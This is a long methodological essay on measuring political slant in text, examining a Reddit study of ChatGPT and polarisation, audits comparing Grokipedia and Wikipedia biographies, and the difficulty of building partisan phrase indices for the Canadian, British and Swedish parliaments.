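Wang and colleagues could not observe who used ChatGPT, so they inferred it from a comment's length, its use of passive verbs, how easily the older model GPT-2 could predict its words, and a detector's estimate of the probability that a human wrote it. For the analysis of replies, they counted a comment as AI-assisted if the detector's estimate was among the lowest 30%. This fixes the AI-assisted share at 30% regardless of the true share, although they report similar results with cutoffs of 10% and 50%.

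The detector seems badly suited to these comments. It gave the median comment only a 16.5% probability of being human, even though three of the four three-month periods in the sample came before ChatGPT was released. OpenAI trained the detector on GPT-2's output and reported about 95% accuracy on passages of 510 tokens, many times the length of a typical Reddit comment. According to its model card, the detector may give inaccurate results on text from ChatGPT.

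Other researchers have found much less AI-written text on Reddit. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, examined 51 Reddit forums from 2022 to 2024. On r/politics, the share of comments they identified as machine-written peaked at 1.28% in September 2023. This figure is deliberately cautious, because they counted only comments of at least 250 tokens that their method rated at least 99% likely to be machine-written. Lowering the 99% threshold to 95% doubled their estimate for Reddit as a whole. *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024) reports that a different detector flagged about 1.3% of Reddit posts before ChatGPT, which was below its false-positive rate, and somewhat more afterwards.

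If 1.28% of comments had help from AI, those comments would have to shift by 0.23 (0.003 ÷ 0.0128), or nearly seven standard deviations, to move a group's average by 0.003. Even if the true share were 10%, the AI-assisted comments would have to shift by almost one standard deviation. The explanation therefore requires either very widespread use of ChatGPT within three months of its release or a change in how people wrote without it.

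### Comments with nothing to count

The average comment has 34 words and the median comment has 21. The lower quartile, median and upper quartile of the slant scores are all 0, so at most a quarter of comments score as liberal and at most a quarter as conservative. Most of the zeros presumably come from comments that contain no listed phrase. The newspaper index would give such a comment no score, but here it counts as neutral, even if it harshly attacks one of the parties.

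The table shows how much this problem depends on length, assuming for illustration that a listed phrase occurs on average once every 100 words.

| Text | Words | Chance of containing no listed phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Median Reddit comment | 21 | 81% |
| Average Reddit comment | 34 | 71% |
| Chatbot answer of moderate length | 300 | 5% |
| Five-minute television segment | 800 | 0.03% |

When a short comment contains a listed phrase, that phrase usually determines its score. Wang and colleagues print one comment in which a user pasted ChatGPT's advice on how House Republicans might resolve a deadlock over electing a Speaker. The advice lists procedural options and possible concessions to the other party. The comment scored 0.053, about 1.5 standard deviations more conservative than the average comment.

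### Almost no agreement with other classifiers

Wang and colleagues checked the index against seven machine-learning measures of political slant. Five were models trained on labelled political text, such as news articles and social media posts. The other two were general-purpose language models used without such training.

All seven classifiers had a positive, statistically significant relation to the phrase score, and Wang and colleagues concluded that the index is broadly consistent with them. But with 6.9 million comments, even a negligible relation is statistically significant. Each classifier accounted for between 0.0001% and 0.0986% of the variation in the phrase score, so the correlations were between 0.001 and 0.031. Even the congressional phrase score that Dutta and colleagues tested on television segments had a correlation of 0.225 with human ratings.

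Lack of phrases can't explain all of this. Suppose every comment is either liberal or conservative, in equal numbers, and the classifier always gets it right. A fraction q of comments contain a listed phrase, which points to the correct side with probability a, and the rest score zero. The correlation is then

r = √q × (2a − 1)

If 20% of comments contain a phrase and the phrase is always correct, r is 0.45. At that same frequency, an r of 0.031 would mean the phrase is correct only 53.5% of the time, barely better than chance.

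The classifiers are not always right, especially on unfamiliar kinds of text, and a 21-word comment contains little information for any method to use. The low correlations therefore don't prove that the phrase index is at fault, but they also don't support the claim that it measures slant in individual comments.

### Is r/politics a conservative forum?

The index assigns 3.47 million comments to conservative-leaning authors and 2.18 million to liberal-leaning ones. Excluding neutral authors, the conservative-leaning share is 61%. This would surprise anyone familiar with r/politics, and evidence from methods that don't count phrases suggests the opposite.

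Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025), in *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, looked at 50,000 posts on the forum from 2022 and 2023, each of which had to link to a news article. Of the 29,589 links whose source had a partisan rating, 74.4% went to liberal sources. They also surveyed 218 active members, after a quiz to confirm that they knew the forum. Of these, 58.6% described themselves as liberal, leaving at most 41.4% for conservatives and moderates combined. However, links and comments can differ in slant, and the survey respondents were paid volunteers who may not represent the forum.

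Other studies classify forums by their users. Xia, Monti and colleagues (2024), in *Integrated or Segregated?*, used scores from −2 (extremely left-wing) to +2 (extremely right-wing), based on how much a forum's users overlap with those of openly partisan forums. On that scale r/politics scored −1. *Political Discussion is Abundant in Non-political Subreddits (and Less Toxic)* (2021) also treats r/politics as left-leaning, and counts 1.22 million left-leaning and 0.37 million right-leaning users across six political forums. Those counts are weaker evidence because they partly depend on the assumption that people who post successfully on r/politics are on the left.

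One possible reason for the discrepancy is that both liberals and conservatives use some of the phrases. "Gas prices", "national debt", "voter ID" and "money laundering" are all on the Republican list, but a liberal may write about gas prices to defend President Biden, or about money laundering to accuse a Republican. The average comment also scores slightly above zero, at 0.001, and a small error in the position of zero can put many authors on the wrong side.

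### When averaging helps

Wang and colleagues prefer the phrase index to the machine-learning measures because it is more transparent. This is a real advantage, since anyone can look up which phrase produced a score and see, for example, that "money laundering" is a doubtful sign of conservatism. They also argue that random errors in their detection of AI-assisted comments are likely to average out over millions of observations. The same argument could apply to the slant scores.

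Averaging reduces random errors. If the random error in individual scores has a standard deviation of 0.035, the average of n scores has an error of about 0.035 ÷ √n. That is 0.0035 for 100 comments, which is large enough to hide a shift of 0.003, but only 0.000035 for a million.

Collecting more comments does not reduce systematic errors. Suppose a forum's comments have a true average of −0.010, but 15% of them mention "gas prices", which adds 0.1 to a comment's score regardless of the writer's views. The measured average will be −0.010 + 0.15 × 0.1, or +0.005, which makes the forum look conservative.

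Comparing two periods removes this error if it stays constant. But if fuel becomes cheaper and the share of comments mentioning gas prices falls from 15% to 12%, the average will drop by 0.003, the size of the shift on Reddit. Such a change in the news would tend to move liberal-leaning and conservative-leaning authors in the same direction, whereas Wang and colleagues found that the two groups moved apart.

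### How random errors can look like polarisation

If researchers group authors by noisy slant scores, random error can make the groups appear to move in opposite directions. Imagine a thousand authors with no political lean. Each writes one comment containing a listed phrase, and by chance half of the phrases are Democratic (−0.1) and half Republican (+0.1). A researcher labels those who used Democratic phrases liberal and the rest conservative. The next month, the phrases are again random, so both groups average about zero. Each group seems to have moved 0.1 towards the centre, although nobody has changed. This is regression to the mean, and a larger sample does not reduce it.

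The Reddit study is vulnerable to this problem because it labelled authors by their comments from June to November 2021, and the last three of those months are also the "before" period of the comparison year. *Confounding and regression adjustment in difference‐in‐differences studies* describes a closely related problem, in which matching groups on their earlier outcomes creates bias through regression to the mean.

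Adding up the published regression coefficients gives the average slant in each period, relative to September–November 2021:

| Period | Liberal-leaning authors | Conservative-leaning authors |
|---|---|---|
| September–November 2021 (used for labelling) | 0 | 0 |
| December 2021–February 2022 | +0.0029 | −0.0029 |
| September–November 2022 | +0.0043 | −0.0020 |
| December 2022–February 2023 (after ChatGPT) | +0.0042 | −0.0023 |

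After ChatGPT's release, liberal-leaning authors moved by −0.0001 and conservative-leaning authors by −0.0003, so neither group moved noticeably away from the centre. Nearly all of the reported effect comes from the previous winter, when both groups moved towards the centre as soon as the labelling period ended. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their result is a deviation from the previous year's pattern rather than an absolute divergence. They treat that pattern as seasonal, but regression to the mean would also produce it.

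Their own checks support this reading. They repeated the analysis with false release dates, expecting to find no polarisation. If the effect comes from the labelling months, its direction should depend on where those months fall in each comparison.

| Release date used | Position of the labelling months | Expected from regression to the mean | Liberal-leaning | Conservative-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
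| 30 November 2022 (true date) | before the date, comparison year | groups move apart | −0.0030 | +0.0026 |
| 30 November 2021 | before the date, test year | groups move together | +0.0033 | −0.0030 |
| 30 May 2022 | after the date, comparison year | groups move together | +0.0036 | −0.0020 |
| 8 November 2022 (midterm elections) | both sides of the date, comparison year | little change | −0.0009 | −0.0004 |

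Wang and colleagues read the reversed signs in the second and third rows as evidence against an existing trend towards polarisation. But a false date should produce an effect near zero, not one as large as the main finding and in the opposite direction.

The effect was also about four times as large among less active authors. Wang and colleagues suggest that these people relied more on ChatGPT, since their comments became longer and more predictable relative to the year before. But an average based on a few comments is noisier, so regression to the mean should be stronger for these authors. The less active liberal-leaning authors moved 0.0084 towards the centre in the comparison year and 0.0002 towards it in the ChatGPT year. Labelling authors by their comments from June to August 2021 alone would remove the overlap and show whether any effect of ChatGPT remains.

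## Grokipedia and Wikipedia biographies of the same politicians

Phrase scores can shift when the questions put to a chatbot or the news discussed on a forum change, and comparing two texts on the same subject avoids much of this problem. In *Is Wikipedia Biased?*, Greenstein and Zhu applied the 1,000 phrases of the newspaper index to 70,668 Wikipedia articles on American politics. Only 40% of the articles contained any of the phrases, and those articles leaned Democratic on average, which could reflect either Wikipedia's wording or its subjects. *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?* (Greenstein and Zhu, 2018) paired 3,918 Wikipedia articles with *Encyclopædia Britannica* articles on the same subjects. Wikipedia scored more Democratic by 0.036, where article scores ranged from −0.61 to 0.62. Its articles were more than twice as long, and adjusting for length reduced the gap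 to 0.013. For the 438 pairs about American politicians, the two encyclopedias had the same average score.

*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compares Grokipedia and Wikipedia biographies of the same politicians. Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia, in October 2025 as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia. xAI's language model Grok writes Grokipedia's articles, while volunteers write Wikipedia's. The comparison covered 1,162 Democratic and Republican politicians in February 2026 and 1,614 in November, from Andrew Jackson to current members of Congress. Both biographies in a pair are about the same person, so the choice of people cannot explain a difference between the sites.

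### A classifier that judges the author

Koch and Posztos's main measure uses an entailment classifier, Political DEBATE, rather than a phrase index. The user supplies a text, called the premise, and a statement about it, called the hypothesis, and the model estimates the probability that the statement is true given the text. Almost any labelling task can take this form, so a researcher can use the model on a new task without first training it on examples.

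In *Political DEBATE*, Burnham, Kahn and colleagues (2024) built the classifier from about 200,000 political documents, including tweets, news articles and congressional newsletters. They paired these with hypotheses such as "The author of this text supports", followed by a politician or policy. To clean the data, they had OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o label the documents again and removed those whose new label differed from the original. This probably removed many ambiguous texts as well as mislabeled ones, so the classifier's test results may overstate its accuracy on hard cases.

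An example from Burnham and colleagues is arguably a hard case. Donald Trump tweeted during cold weather in New York that "we need global warming!", and they count the hypothesis that he supports global warming as true. Many readers would take the tweet as a joke mocking climate science.

Burnham and colleagues recommend using the classifier without extra training only on short texts and familiar concepts, and always checking some results by hand. Koch and Posztos scored one sentence at a time but report no check against human labels. They tested each sentence against two hypotheses, "The author of this text supports conservatives" and the same statement about liberals, and averaged the probabilities over the biography:

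lean = average probability for conservatives − average probability for liberals

Their example is a pair of sentences reporting that Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, signed a law in April 2019 banning abortion once a fetal heartbeat is detectable. The Grokipedia sentence opens with "A longstanding pro-life advocate" and adds that a heartbeat is typically detectable at around six weeks. The classifier's probability that the author supports conservatives was 0.000005 for the Wikipedia sentence and 0.9999996 for the Grokipedia one.

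Opponents of abortion call themselves "pro-life", so there is a good case for calling this partisan framing. But the phrase also describes DeWine's politics, and one of his critics could have written it. Most people would probably see a modest difference between the two sentences, but the classifier's output goes from almost 0 to almost 1.

A biography's lean is roughly the share of sentences labelled conservative minus the share labelled liberal, if most sentences score near 0 or 1. DeWine's lean was 0.056 on Wikipedia and 0.182 on Grokipedia, a difference of about one sentence in eight.

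### Republicans move right and Democrats split

The lean shift is Grokipedia's lean minus Wikipedia's, so a positive shift means that Grokipedia's version scores as more conservative. The results for February were:

| | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Number of biographies | 572 | 590 |
| Share that shift right | 89% | 53% |
| Change in probability for conservatives | +0.129 | +0.044 |
| Change in probability for liberals | +0.002 | +0.043 |
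| Average lean shift | +0.126 | +0.001 |

Grok's general writing style does not explain the Republican shift. The average shift was only 0.002 across all 98,013 biographies that Koch and Posztos could match, most of which are about people outside American politics. The party averages were almost the same in November, although xAI had apparently rewritten part of Grokipedia in March.

The Democratic average hides movement in both directions. For 1,022 politicians who had served in Congress, Koch and Posztos compared the November leans with DW-NOMINATE, the left–right score from roll-call votes. Each additional unit of DW-NOMINATE raised lean by 0.437 on Grokipedia and 0.210 on Wikipedia. The difference between the two lines is

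lean shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × DW-NOMINATE score

| DW-NOMINATE score | Predicted lean shift |
|---|---|
| −0.6 (very liberal) | −0.069 |
| −0.3 | −0.001 |
| 0 | +0.067 |
| +0.3 | +0.135 |
| +0.6 (very conservative) | +0.203 |

The predicted shift is zero at a score of about −0.3, which is an ordinary score for a Democrat. Democrats left of that score tend to shift left on Grokipedia and more moderate ones tend to shift right, so the party splits nearly in half.

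Grokipedia's slope is 2.08 times Wikipedia's (95% confidence interval 1.99 to 2.17). Random errors in DW-NOMINATE would flatten both slopes by the same proportion, so they would not change this ratio. The ratio is also close to 2 within each party, so it does not only reflect a gap between Democrats and Republicans. Yan and colleagues could barely rank members of the same party using scores from congressional speech, but a biography can describe a politician's record directly.

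Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum rather than favouring a party. The evidence for stretching is strong, but according to the formula, a politician at +0.6 moves right about three times as far as one at −0.6 moves left. This asymmetry could reflect a general shift to the right as well as a stretch. It doesn't prove favouritism, because zero on DW-NOMINATE isn't necessarily a neutral point and the classifier may detect conservative language more readily than liberal language.

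They also looked for signs of Musk's own political interests. Biographies of the 27 Republicans in races where his America PAC, a campaign spending group, had spent at least $100,000 shifted by an average of 0.172, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in comparable races without its money. With so few politicians, the test can rule out a large extra shift but not a small one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.039 to 0.072.

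### Describing a position or endorsing it

A biography can score as conservative because it takes a conservative's side or because it describes the person's conservative positions. Koch and Posztos acknowledge that the classifier cannot distinguish the two cases. Lean rises with a politician's DW-NOMINATE score even on Wikipedia, which suggests that describing a politician's positions is enough to affect it.

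Doubling the share of sentences that describe a politician's positions could double the slope. Suppose neutral descriptions of the person's political positions make up 10% of the sentences in every Wikipedia biography and 20% in every Grokipedia biography. If the classifier treats description as support, a strong conservative's lean is 0.10 on Wikipedia and 0.20 on Grokipedia, and a strong liberal's is −0.10 and −0.20. Grokipedia's slope is then twice Wikipedia's, even though neither site uses partisan framing.

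Lean is an average over sentences, so a longer article does not automatically score further from zero, but it may have more space for politics. Koch and Posztos found a similar ratio in the third of pairs closest in length. This makes length a less likely explanation, although two articles of equal length can still give different amounts of space to politics.

Extra description does not explain the results for Democrats very well. It should have raised mainly the probability for liberals, but both probabilities rose by about the same amount, possibly because Grokipedia includes more criticism of Democrats from the right. In *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) give an anecdotal example. The introduction to the Grokipedia article on Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic congresswoman, mentions the backlash after she called Israel a "racist state". Nobody seems to have counted such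 passages by party.

### What the phrase check adds

Koch and Posztos also counted phrases that Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy had identified as partisan in the Congresses of 1995 to 2017. Republican phrases were more frequent in Grokipedia's biographies of Republicans than in Wikipedia's (P < 10⁻¹⁴). There was no significant difference in biographies of Democrats (P = 0.52).

The phrase count uses no language model, so an oddity in Political DEBATE, such as oversensitivity to the words "pro-life advocate", could not have produced its result. But both methods are affected by descriptions of a politician's positions. A neutral sentence about a senator's votes for "tax relief" contains a Republican phrase, and the classifier may also label it conservative. The agreement between the methods therefore makes it more likely that the texts really differ, but doesn't show that they differ in framing.

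The P-values also do not show how large the change is. If they come from an ordinary paired test on the February biographies, the Republican result is at least 7.7 standard errors from zero. Dividing by the square root of the sample size gives

7.7 ÷ √572 = 0.32

so the average change is at least about a third of its standard deviation across biographies. The same calculation for Democrats gives 0.03. The contrast between the parties is therefore real, but a third of a standard deviation could mean one extra phrase per article or ten.

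Koch and Posztos do not specify whether "more frequent" means per article or per word. This choice reversed the result when Greenstein and Zhu compared Wikipedia with *Britannica*. Wikipedia was more Democratic per article but more Republican per word.

Another weakness is the period the phrase list covers. It ends almost ten years before the November biographies, and some of the politicians died more than a century before it begins. The list may lack newer partisan phrases and link older language to the wrong party, since the party associated with phrases such as "minimum wage" has changed over time.

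The most important gap is that the check does not test the stretch. If Grokipedia moves the most liberal politicians to the left, Democratic phrases should become more frequent in their biographies, but Koch and Posztos report only Republican phrases, and only by party. The check does support the shift among Republicans. In Democrats' biographies, Koch and Posztos found no rise in Republican phrases, although the classifier's probability for conservatives rose by 0.044. This might be because Grokipedia criticizes Democrats in words that are not on the congressional list.

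### Other audits of Grokipedia

Triedman and Mantzarlis collected nearly all of Grokipedia's 885,000 articles within days of its launch. They used embeddings to measure how similar each passage was to the closest passage in the matching Wikipedia article, on a scale where 1 means identical. Articles that credited Wikipedia as their source averaged 0.90, and the rest averaged 0.77. Articles on American and British elected officials averaged below 0.8, so xAI's model had rewritten articles on politicians more heavily than those on most subjects.

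They mention differences between parties only for Britain, whereas Koch and Posztos found a large difference in the United States. The two results are compatible because similarity measures how much a text has changed, not in which direction. Triedman and Mantzarlis point out that similarity can also miss a one-word change that alters the framing. The two DeWine sentences would probably count as very similar.

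Two further comparisons suggest that the differences are concentrated in certain articles and kinds of wording. Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study* (2026) describes an analysis of nearly 18,000 article pairs. Many matched closely, but a substantial minority differed markedly in style, sources and political leaning. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026) maps the people and groups in paired articles and the relations between them. These maps were largely the same on both sites, but praise and the language of conflict differed on some topics.

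In *Is Grokipedia Right-Leaning?*, Eibl, Coppolillo and colleagues (2026) compared the two sites' articles on six disputed issues, including abortion, gun control and immigration, scoring each sentence with a classifier trained on newspaper articles. Grokipedia scored further right than Wikipedia on all six issues, but most articles on both sites leaned left. On four issues, Grokipedia's sentences also clustered more at the two extremes, which resembles the wider spread in the biographies.

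The finding that both sites lean left depends on the classifier's midpoint, which may not be neutral for an encyclopedia. The classifier also seems to respond to subject matter. Eibl and colleagues give a sentence about the number of people killed in the Sandy Hook school shooting as an example of left-leaning text, and one about gun rights in the Czech Republic as an example of right-leaning text. Both sentences mostly state facts.

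*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) has the results that are hardest to reconcile with Koch and Posztos's. The study covered 1,394 members of governments around the world. Four language models, including Grok, rated each article from −2 (strongly biased against the person) to +2 (strongly biased in favour), and all four rated Grokipedia as less neutral than Wikipedia. Vlahos and colleagues then related the ratings to experts' scores of each politician's party. Their regressions explained 22% of the variation in ratings on Grokipedia and 6% on Wikipedia. This difference fits Koch and Posztos's steeper slope, but the regressions also account for which model gave each rating, so some of the explained variation is not due to ideology.

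The two studies differ on left-wing politicians. Koch and Posztos suggest that Grok may write about each politician as that politician's supporters would, which should produce flattering articles about both sides. Vlahos and colleagues found Grokipedia 0.165 points more favourable than Wikipedia to a politician whose party was average on every measure, but this advantage grew by 0.226 points for each standard deviation the party was further right on economics. By this formula, the advantage disappears when the party is 0.73 standard deviations left of average on economics (0.165 ÷ 0.226), and politicians from parties further left fare worse on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia.

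That looks more like a preference for the economic right than like articles written by each politician's own supporters. It is not a direct contradiction, because few of these politicians are likely to be American and an article can favour a politician without sounding conservative or liberal. Vlahos and colleagues also note that nobody has checked the models' ratings against human ratings.

### Pairs as a control for topic

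Pairing works by subtraction. In the simplest case, a text's score is the sum of an effect of its subject, an effect of its source, and random error. With error left out, the two biographies of one politician score

Wikipedia = subject + w

Grokipedia = subject + g

so the difference is g − w, whatever the subject contributes. If both biographies of Barack Obama mention the Affordable Care Act equally often, the phrase "affordable care" has no effect on the difference. Rozado's chatbot texts about 290 public figures could be scored in this way, by comparing each one with a human-written article about the same person.

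Subtraction does not remove differences in what the two texts say about their shared subject. If only one biography discusses Obama's health law, "affordable care" still affects the result. Greenstein and Zhu reduced this problem by having a copy editor check whether each phrase had an alternative wording with the same meaning. The editor found alternatives for 638 of the 1,000 phrases, such as "estate tax" for "death tax", but none for "Saddam Hussein". The results held when they used only those 638 phrases. A stricter version would compare only sentences that report the same event, as the DeWine pair does.

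An average over pairs can also hide differences that cancel out. Wikipedia and *Britannica* had the same average score for American politicians, but the averages would also match if one placed Democrats further left and Republicans further right by equal amounts. Koch and Posztos found this kind of stretch because they related each difference to the politician's own ideology.

The difference g − w uses Wikipedia as its baseline, and Wikipedia may not be neutral either. Vlahos and colleagues cite an earlier study by Rozado that found a mild to moderate tendency for Wikipedia to associate right-of-centre figures with more negative sentiment. If Wikipedia does have this tendency, part of the Republican shift on Grokipedia could be a move towards neutrality, but researchers cannot tell how much from the pairs alone. They would also need biographies of the same politicians written by other language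 models to tell whether the stretch is particular to Grok.

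## Other parliaments and other languages

The phrase counts in the Grokipedia study, like nearly all earlier scores, compare a text with the speech of two American parties. But people also ask chatbots about British elections and Indian labour law, and many ask in languages other than English. Scoring those answers properly requires an index built from speeches in the relevant country's parliament. Canada's House of Commons is among the best documented cases, and almost every step of the American method needs changing there.

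### An American list and a British answer

Many of the phrases that identify a party in Congress are names that matter only in the United States. *Word Embeddings for the Analysis of Ideological Placement in Parliamentary Corpora* (Rheault and Cochrane, 2019) lists the words and phrases closest to each end of a left–right scale derived from speeches in the House of Representatives. Those at the right end include "Obamacare", "Missouri River" and "Nebraska", and those at the left end include "Congressional Black Caucus" and "Brooklyn". Answers about Britain or India will rarely contain any of these.

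When an index built from American phrases scores an answer about another country's politics, the score depends on a few general phrases whose American associations may not apply. "Minimum wage" was on the Democratic list of the newspaper index, so it would count as Democratic even in a chatbot's explanation of how a Conservative government raised Britain's minimum wage. Britain calls its tax on estates "inheritance tax", so an index built only from "estate tax" and "death tax" would give an answer about it no score at all. Some words also refer to different things in different countries, such as "Congress", which is a legislature in the United States and a political party in India.

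A score from an American phrase list therefore measures how much an answer resembles American partisan speech, whatever country the answer is about. Researchers could use it to study whether chatbots bring American vocabulary into other countries' debates, but not to tell whether an answer favours Labour or the Conservatives in Britain, or the Congress party or the BJP in India.

### Speakers and their ideology

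Building a Canadian index starts with choosing the speakers. Canada's House of Commons usually has four or five parties. The New Democrats are on the left, the Liberals near the centre and the Conservatives on the right, while the Bloc Québécois wants independence for Quebec. In *Text to Ideology or Text to Party Status?*, Hirst, Riabinin and colleagues (2010) compared only the Liberals and the conservative parties, because the left-wing parties had few members in the first Parliament they studied. This gives the two sides an American-style index needs but leaves out the left of Canadian politics.

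Members of Canada's Parliament may speak English or French, and professional translators put everything into the other language, so the published English record is partly the translators' wording. An English phrase that seems typical of the Bloc Québécois, whose members come from French-speaking Quebec, may be one that the translators prefer.

Parliamentary rules also affect the record. Godbout, Vallee Dubois and Cochrane conclude that the Canadian Parliament's rules have affected how members represent voters, although they note that researchers widely assume speech to be legislators' least constrained activity, since party leaders watch recorded votes more closely.

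The next step, scoring each speaker's ideology, is harder. Gentzkow and Shapiro used the presidential vote in each legislator's district, but Canada has no presidential election. Roll-call scores such as DW-NOMINATE also help little, because members of a Canadian party almost always vote the same way, so their votes can't be used to distinguish a moderate Liberal from a radical one.

Votes don't put the Canadian parties in a sensible order. *Legislative Voting in the Canadian Parliament* mapped the votes of three Parliaments between 1994 and 2008, much as DW-NOMINATE maps those of Congress. The main dimension separated the governing party from the opposition, and the second separated the Bloc from the other parties. In the Parliament of 2006–08, the Conservatives and the New Democrats both appeared near the centre, although they take opposite sides on most issues.

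A researcher can instead give each party a position taken from a survey of experts. The formula of the newspaper index then still works, with the party's position in place of the Bush vote:

share of the phrase = a + b × party position

But every member of a party now has the same position, so a hundred Liberals supply only one point on the line. Suppose experts place five parties at −2, −1, 0, +1 and +2, and only one party uses a certain phrase, which makes up 10% of that party's use of the listed phrases. If that party is at −2, the slope b is −0.02, and if it is at −1, the slope is −0.01. If it is the centre party, the slope is zero, so the phrase has no effect on the index even though it identifies that party perfectly.

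Regional parties cause a different error. Hirst and colleagues class the Bloc as left-wing, so phrases about Quebec could get a left-wing slope. A Montreal newspaper would then look left-wing for much the same reason that the *Chicago Defender* looked Democratic.

Another option is to drop the single scale and compare a text with each party separately. A Swedish version of the newspaper index does this for about 130 newspapers and the eight parties in the Swedish parliament, using text from 2014 to 2019. It measures how evenly a newspaper's language resembles that of the different parties, and the newspapers barely differed. Swedish newspapers may really be that balanced, or the measure may not detect their differences.

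### Phrases that reveal who governs

In Canada the prime minister and other ministers sit in the House of Commons, where the opposition questions them. A party's vocabulary may therefore depend more on whether it is in power than on what it believes.

Hirst and colleagues tested this with speeches from two Parliaments in which the parties had opposite roles. The Liberals governed in the first (speeches from 1997 to 2000) and the Conservatives in the second (2006 to 2008). For each Parliament, the researchers combined each member's speeches into one document and trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier that finds the word weights that best separate two groups. They tested each classifier on other members of the same Parliament and then on the other Parliament. The table gives the percentage of members assigned to the correct side, using the English text.

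| Trained on | Tested on | Question period | Debates | Always guessing the larger side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2000 | 1997–2000 | 96.9 | 83.3 | 65.5 |
| 2006–08 | 2006–08 | 88.3 | 72.3 | 55.8 |
| 1997–2000 | 2006–08 | 43.3 | 44.6 | 55.8 |
| 2006–08 | 1997–2000 | 34.5 | 36.2 | 65.5 |

The classifier did as well within one Parliament as similar classifiers had on the US Congress, but across Parliaments it did worse than always guessing the larger side. Hirst (2014) later described its answers as systematically wrong, as if it had learned to recognise governments and so labelled the new Conservative ministers as Liberals.

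The bottom two rows don't quite prove that, because they show that the classifier failed to transfer but not why. The Liberals were the larger group in the first Parliament and the conservatives in the second. A classifier that recognised nothing useful might always predict the larger group from its training data. It would then score 44.2% in the third row and 34.5% in the fourth, which are almost exactly the actual scores.

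The words themselves are better evidence. In question period, the words most typical of the governing Liberals included "member", "we", "bloc" and "québécois". All four were typical of the Conservatives once they governed. "Prime" (from "prime minister") was the most typical Conservative word in the first Parliament and the second most typical Liberal word in the later one, when each party was in opposition. Ministers say "we" for the government and address "the honourable member", while the opposition asks about the prime minister.

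Words for positive emotion were also typical of the governing party, whether Liberal or Conservative. Hirst and colleagues counted words for positive and negative emotion in the question periods and subtracted one proportion from the other. Using only this difference, they identified the side of 81% of members in the first Parliament, where always guessing the larger side would have been right for 60.5%.

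The researchers also added the left-wing parties to the opposition. If the classifier had relied on ideology, combining New Democrats with conservatives should have sharply reduced its accuracy. In the first Parliament, its accuracy in question period fell only from 96.9% to 95.6%. In the second, where the New Democrats and the Bloc joined the Liberals, it fell from 88.3% to 78.2%, so ideology may have mattered a little there.

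A phrase index would avoid some of this because it drops very common words such as "we" and "why". But when Hirst and colleagues removed the 500 most frequent words, the classifier still identified 92.9% of members in the first Parliament's question period. Some of the remaining words reflected ideology, such as "housing" for the Liberals and "taxpayer" for the conservatives. Others were "congratulate" and "excellent" on the government side, and "resign" and "mismanage" on the opposition side.

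### Separating ideology from power

With speeches from two governments, a researcher can estimate the two effects separately. Suppose that, for every 10,000 words, Conservatives say "failed policy" 2.0 times more than Liberals while in opposition, and 1.6 times less while in government. These figures are invented. If i is the part due to ideology and g the part due to being in opposition, then

i + g = 2.0

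i − g = −1.6

so i is 0.2 and g is 1.8. Nearly all of the difference comes from the party's role, and the phrase should not be on the list.

This correction assumes that nothing else changed between the two governments. It also doesn't work for a party that never governs. The New Democrats were in opposition in both Parliaments, so their speeches can't be used to separate left-wing language from opposition language.

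Hirst and colleagues also trained a classifier on both Parliaments together. For members who had sat in only one of them, accuracy in question period was 81.7%, compared with 51.9% for always guessing the larger side. The classifier may have picked up ideological vocabulary that survives a change of government, or it may have learned the disputes specific to each Parliament. The conservatives often brought up HRDC, a federal department, in the first Parliament, and the Liberals often brought up Brian Mulroney, a former Conservative prime minister, in the second. For members who had sat in both Parliaments, accuracy was 66.9%, barely above the 64.0% for always guessing the larger side.

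Rheault and Cochrane had more success with far more text, using Canadian speeches from 1901 to 2018. They trained a small neural network to predict each word from up to 20 words on either side, together with the speaker's party and Parliament. This produced 200 numbers for each party in each Parliament that summarise how its members use words. They also gave the network the speaker's province, whether the speaker was in the cabinet and whether the speaker's party was in power, so that it could separate those influences from the party's.

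The researchers then looked for the direction in which the parties' numbers differed most. It ran from the New Democrats through the Liberals and Conservatives to the Reform Party, generally considered Canada's most conservative. Parties' positions along it correlated at 0.869 with surveys of experts and put 88% of pairs of parties in the same order as the experts. For Britain the figures were 0.910 and 83%. A parliament with strict party discipline can therefore supply a left–right scale. But these results are for whole parties over whole Parliaments, and don't show how well the scale would work on a news article or a chatbot answer.

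The European Parliament is another useful test because it has no government and opposition in the usual sense. Hirst reports that vocabulary there distinguished left from right fairly accurately. Left-wing speakers used "unions", "equality" and "gender" more, while right-wing speakers used "competitiveness", "Christian" and "subsidiarity" (the principle that decisions belong at the lowest practical level of government) more. Congress may resemble the European Parliament more than it resembles Canada's Parliament, since the president and cabinet are not members of Congress and parties have less control over their members. Hirst and colleagues suggest this explains the better American results, but call it speculation.

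The British evidence is open to the same doubt as the Canadian evidence. The British measure that Gentzkow and colleagues criticised comes from classifiers trained separately on each session of the House of Commons from 1935 to 2013. On average, they correctly identified whether a member was Labour or Conservative about 74% of the time. Accuracy was highest around 1987, under Margaret Thatcher, and lowest during the Second World War, when the two parties governed together. The wartime fall could reflect political agreement, but with neither party in opposition, members would have attacked each other less even if their beliefs had not changed. The measure's correlation with the gap between the two parties' manifestos was only about 0.16.

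Where several parties bargain over coalitions, tone can depend on the prospects for cooperation as well as on who is in office. In *Debating the Populist Pariah*, Calvo et al. (2024) studied how Sweden's established parties talk about the Sweden Democrats, a right-wing populist party. They argue that parties use negative language to keep such a rival isolated, and have less reason to do so as cooperation becomes more likely. A phrase list built during the years of isolation would count some of that hostility as ideology.

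The most encouraging recent evidence also comes from Sweden, where Engstrom et al. (2026) found that measures of polarisation computed from parliamentary speech closely followed those computed from surveys, including the division into left and right blocs. Engstrom et al. attribute the disagreements between the methods to party discipline, deliberate vagueness and the choice of audience rather than to faulty measurement. They conclude that speech can be a valid source when researchers check it properly against outside evidence. However, a phrase index also requires each phrase to mean the same thing outside parliament, which a measure of the distance between parties does not.

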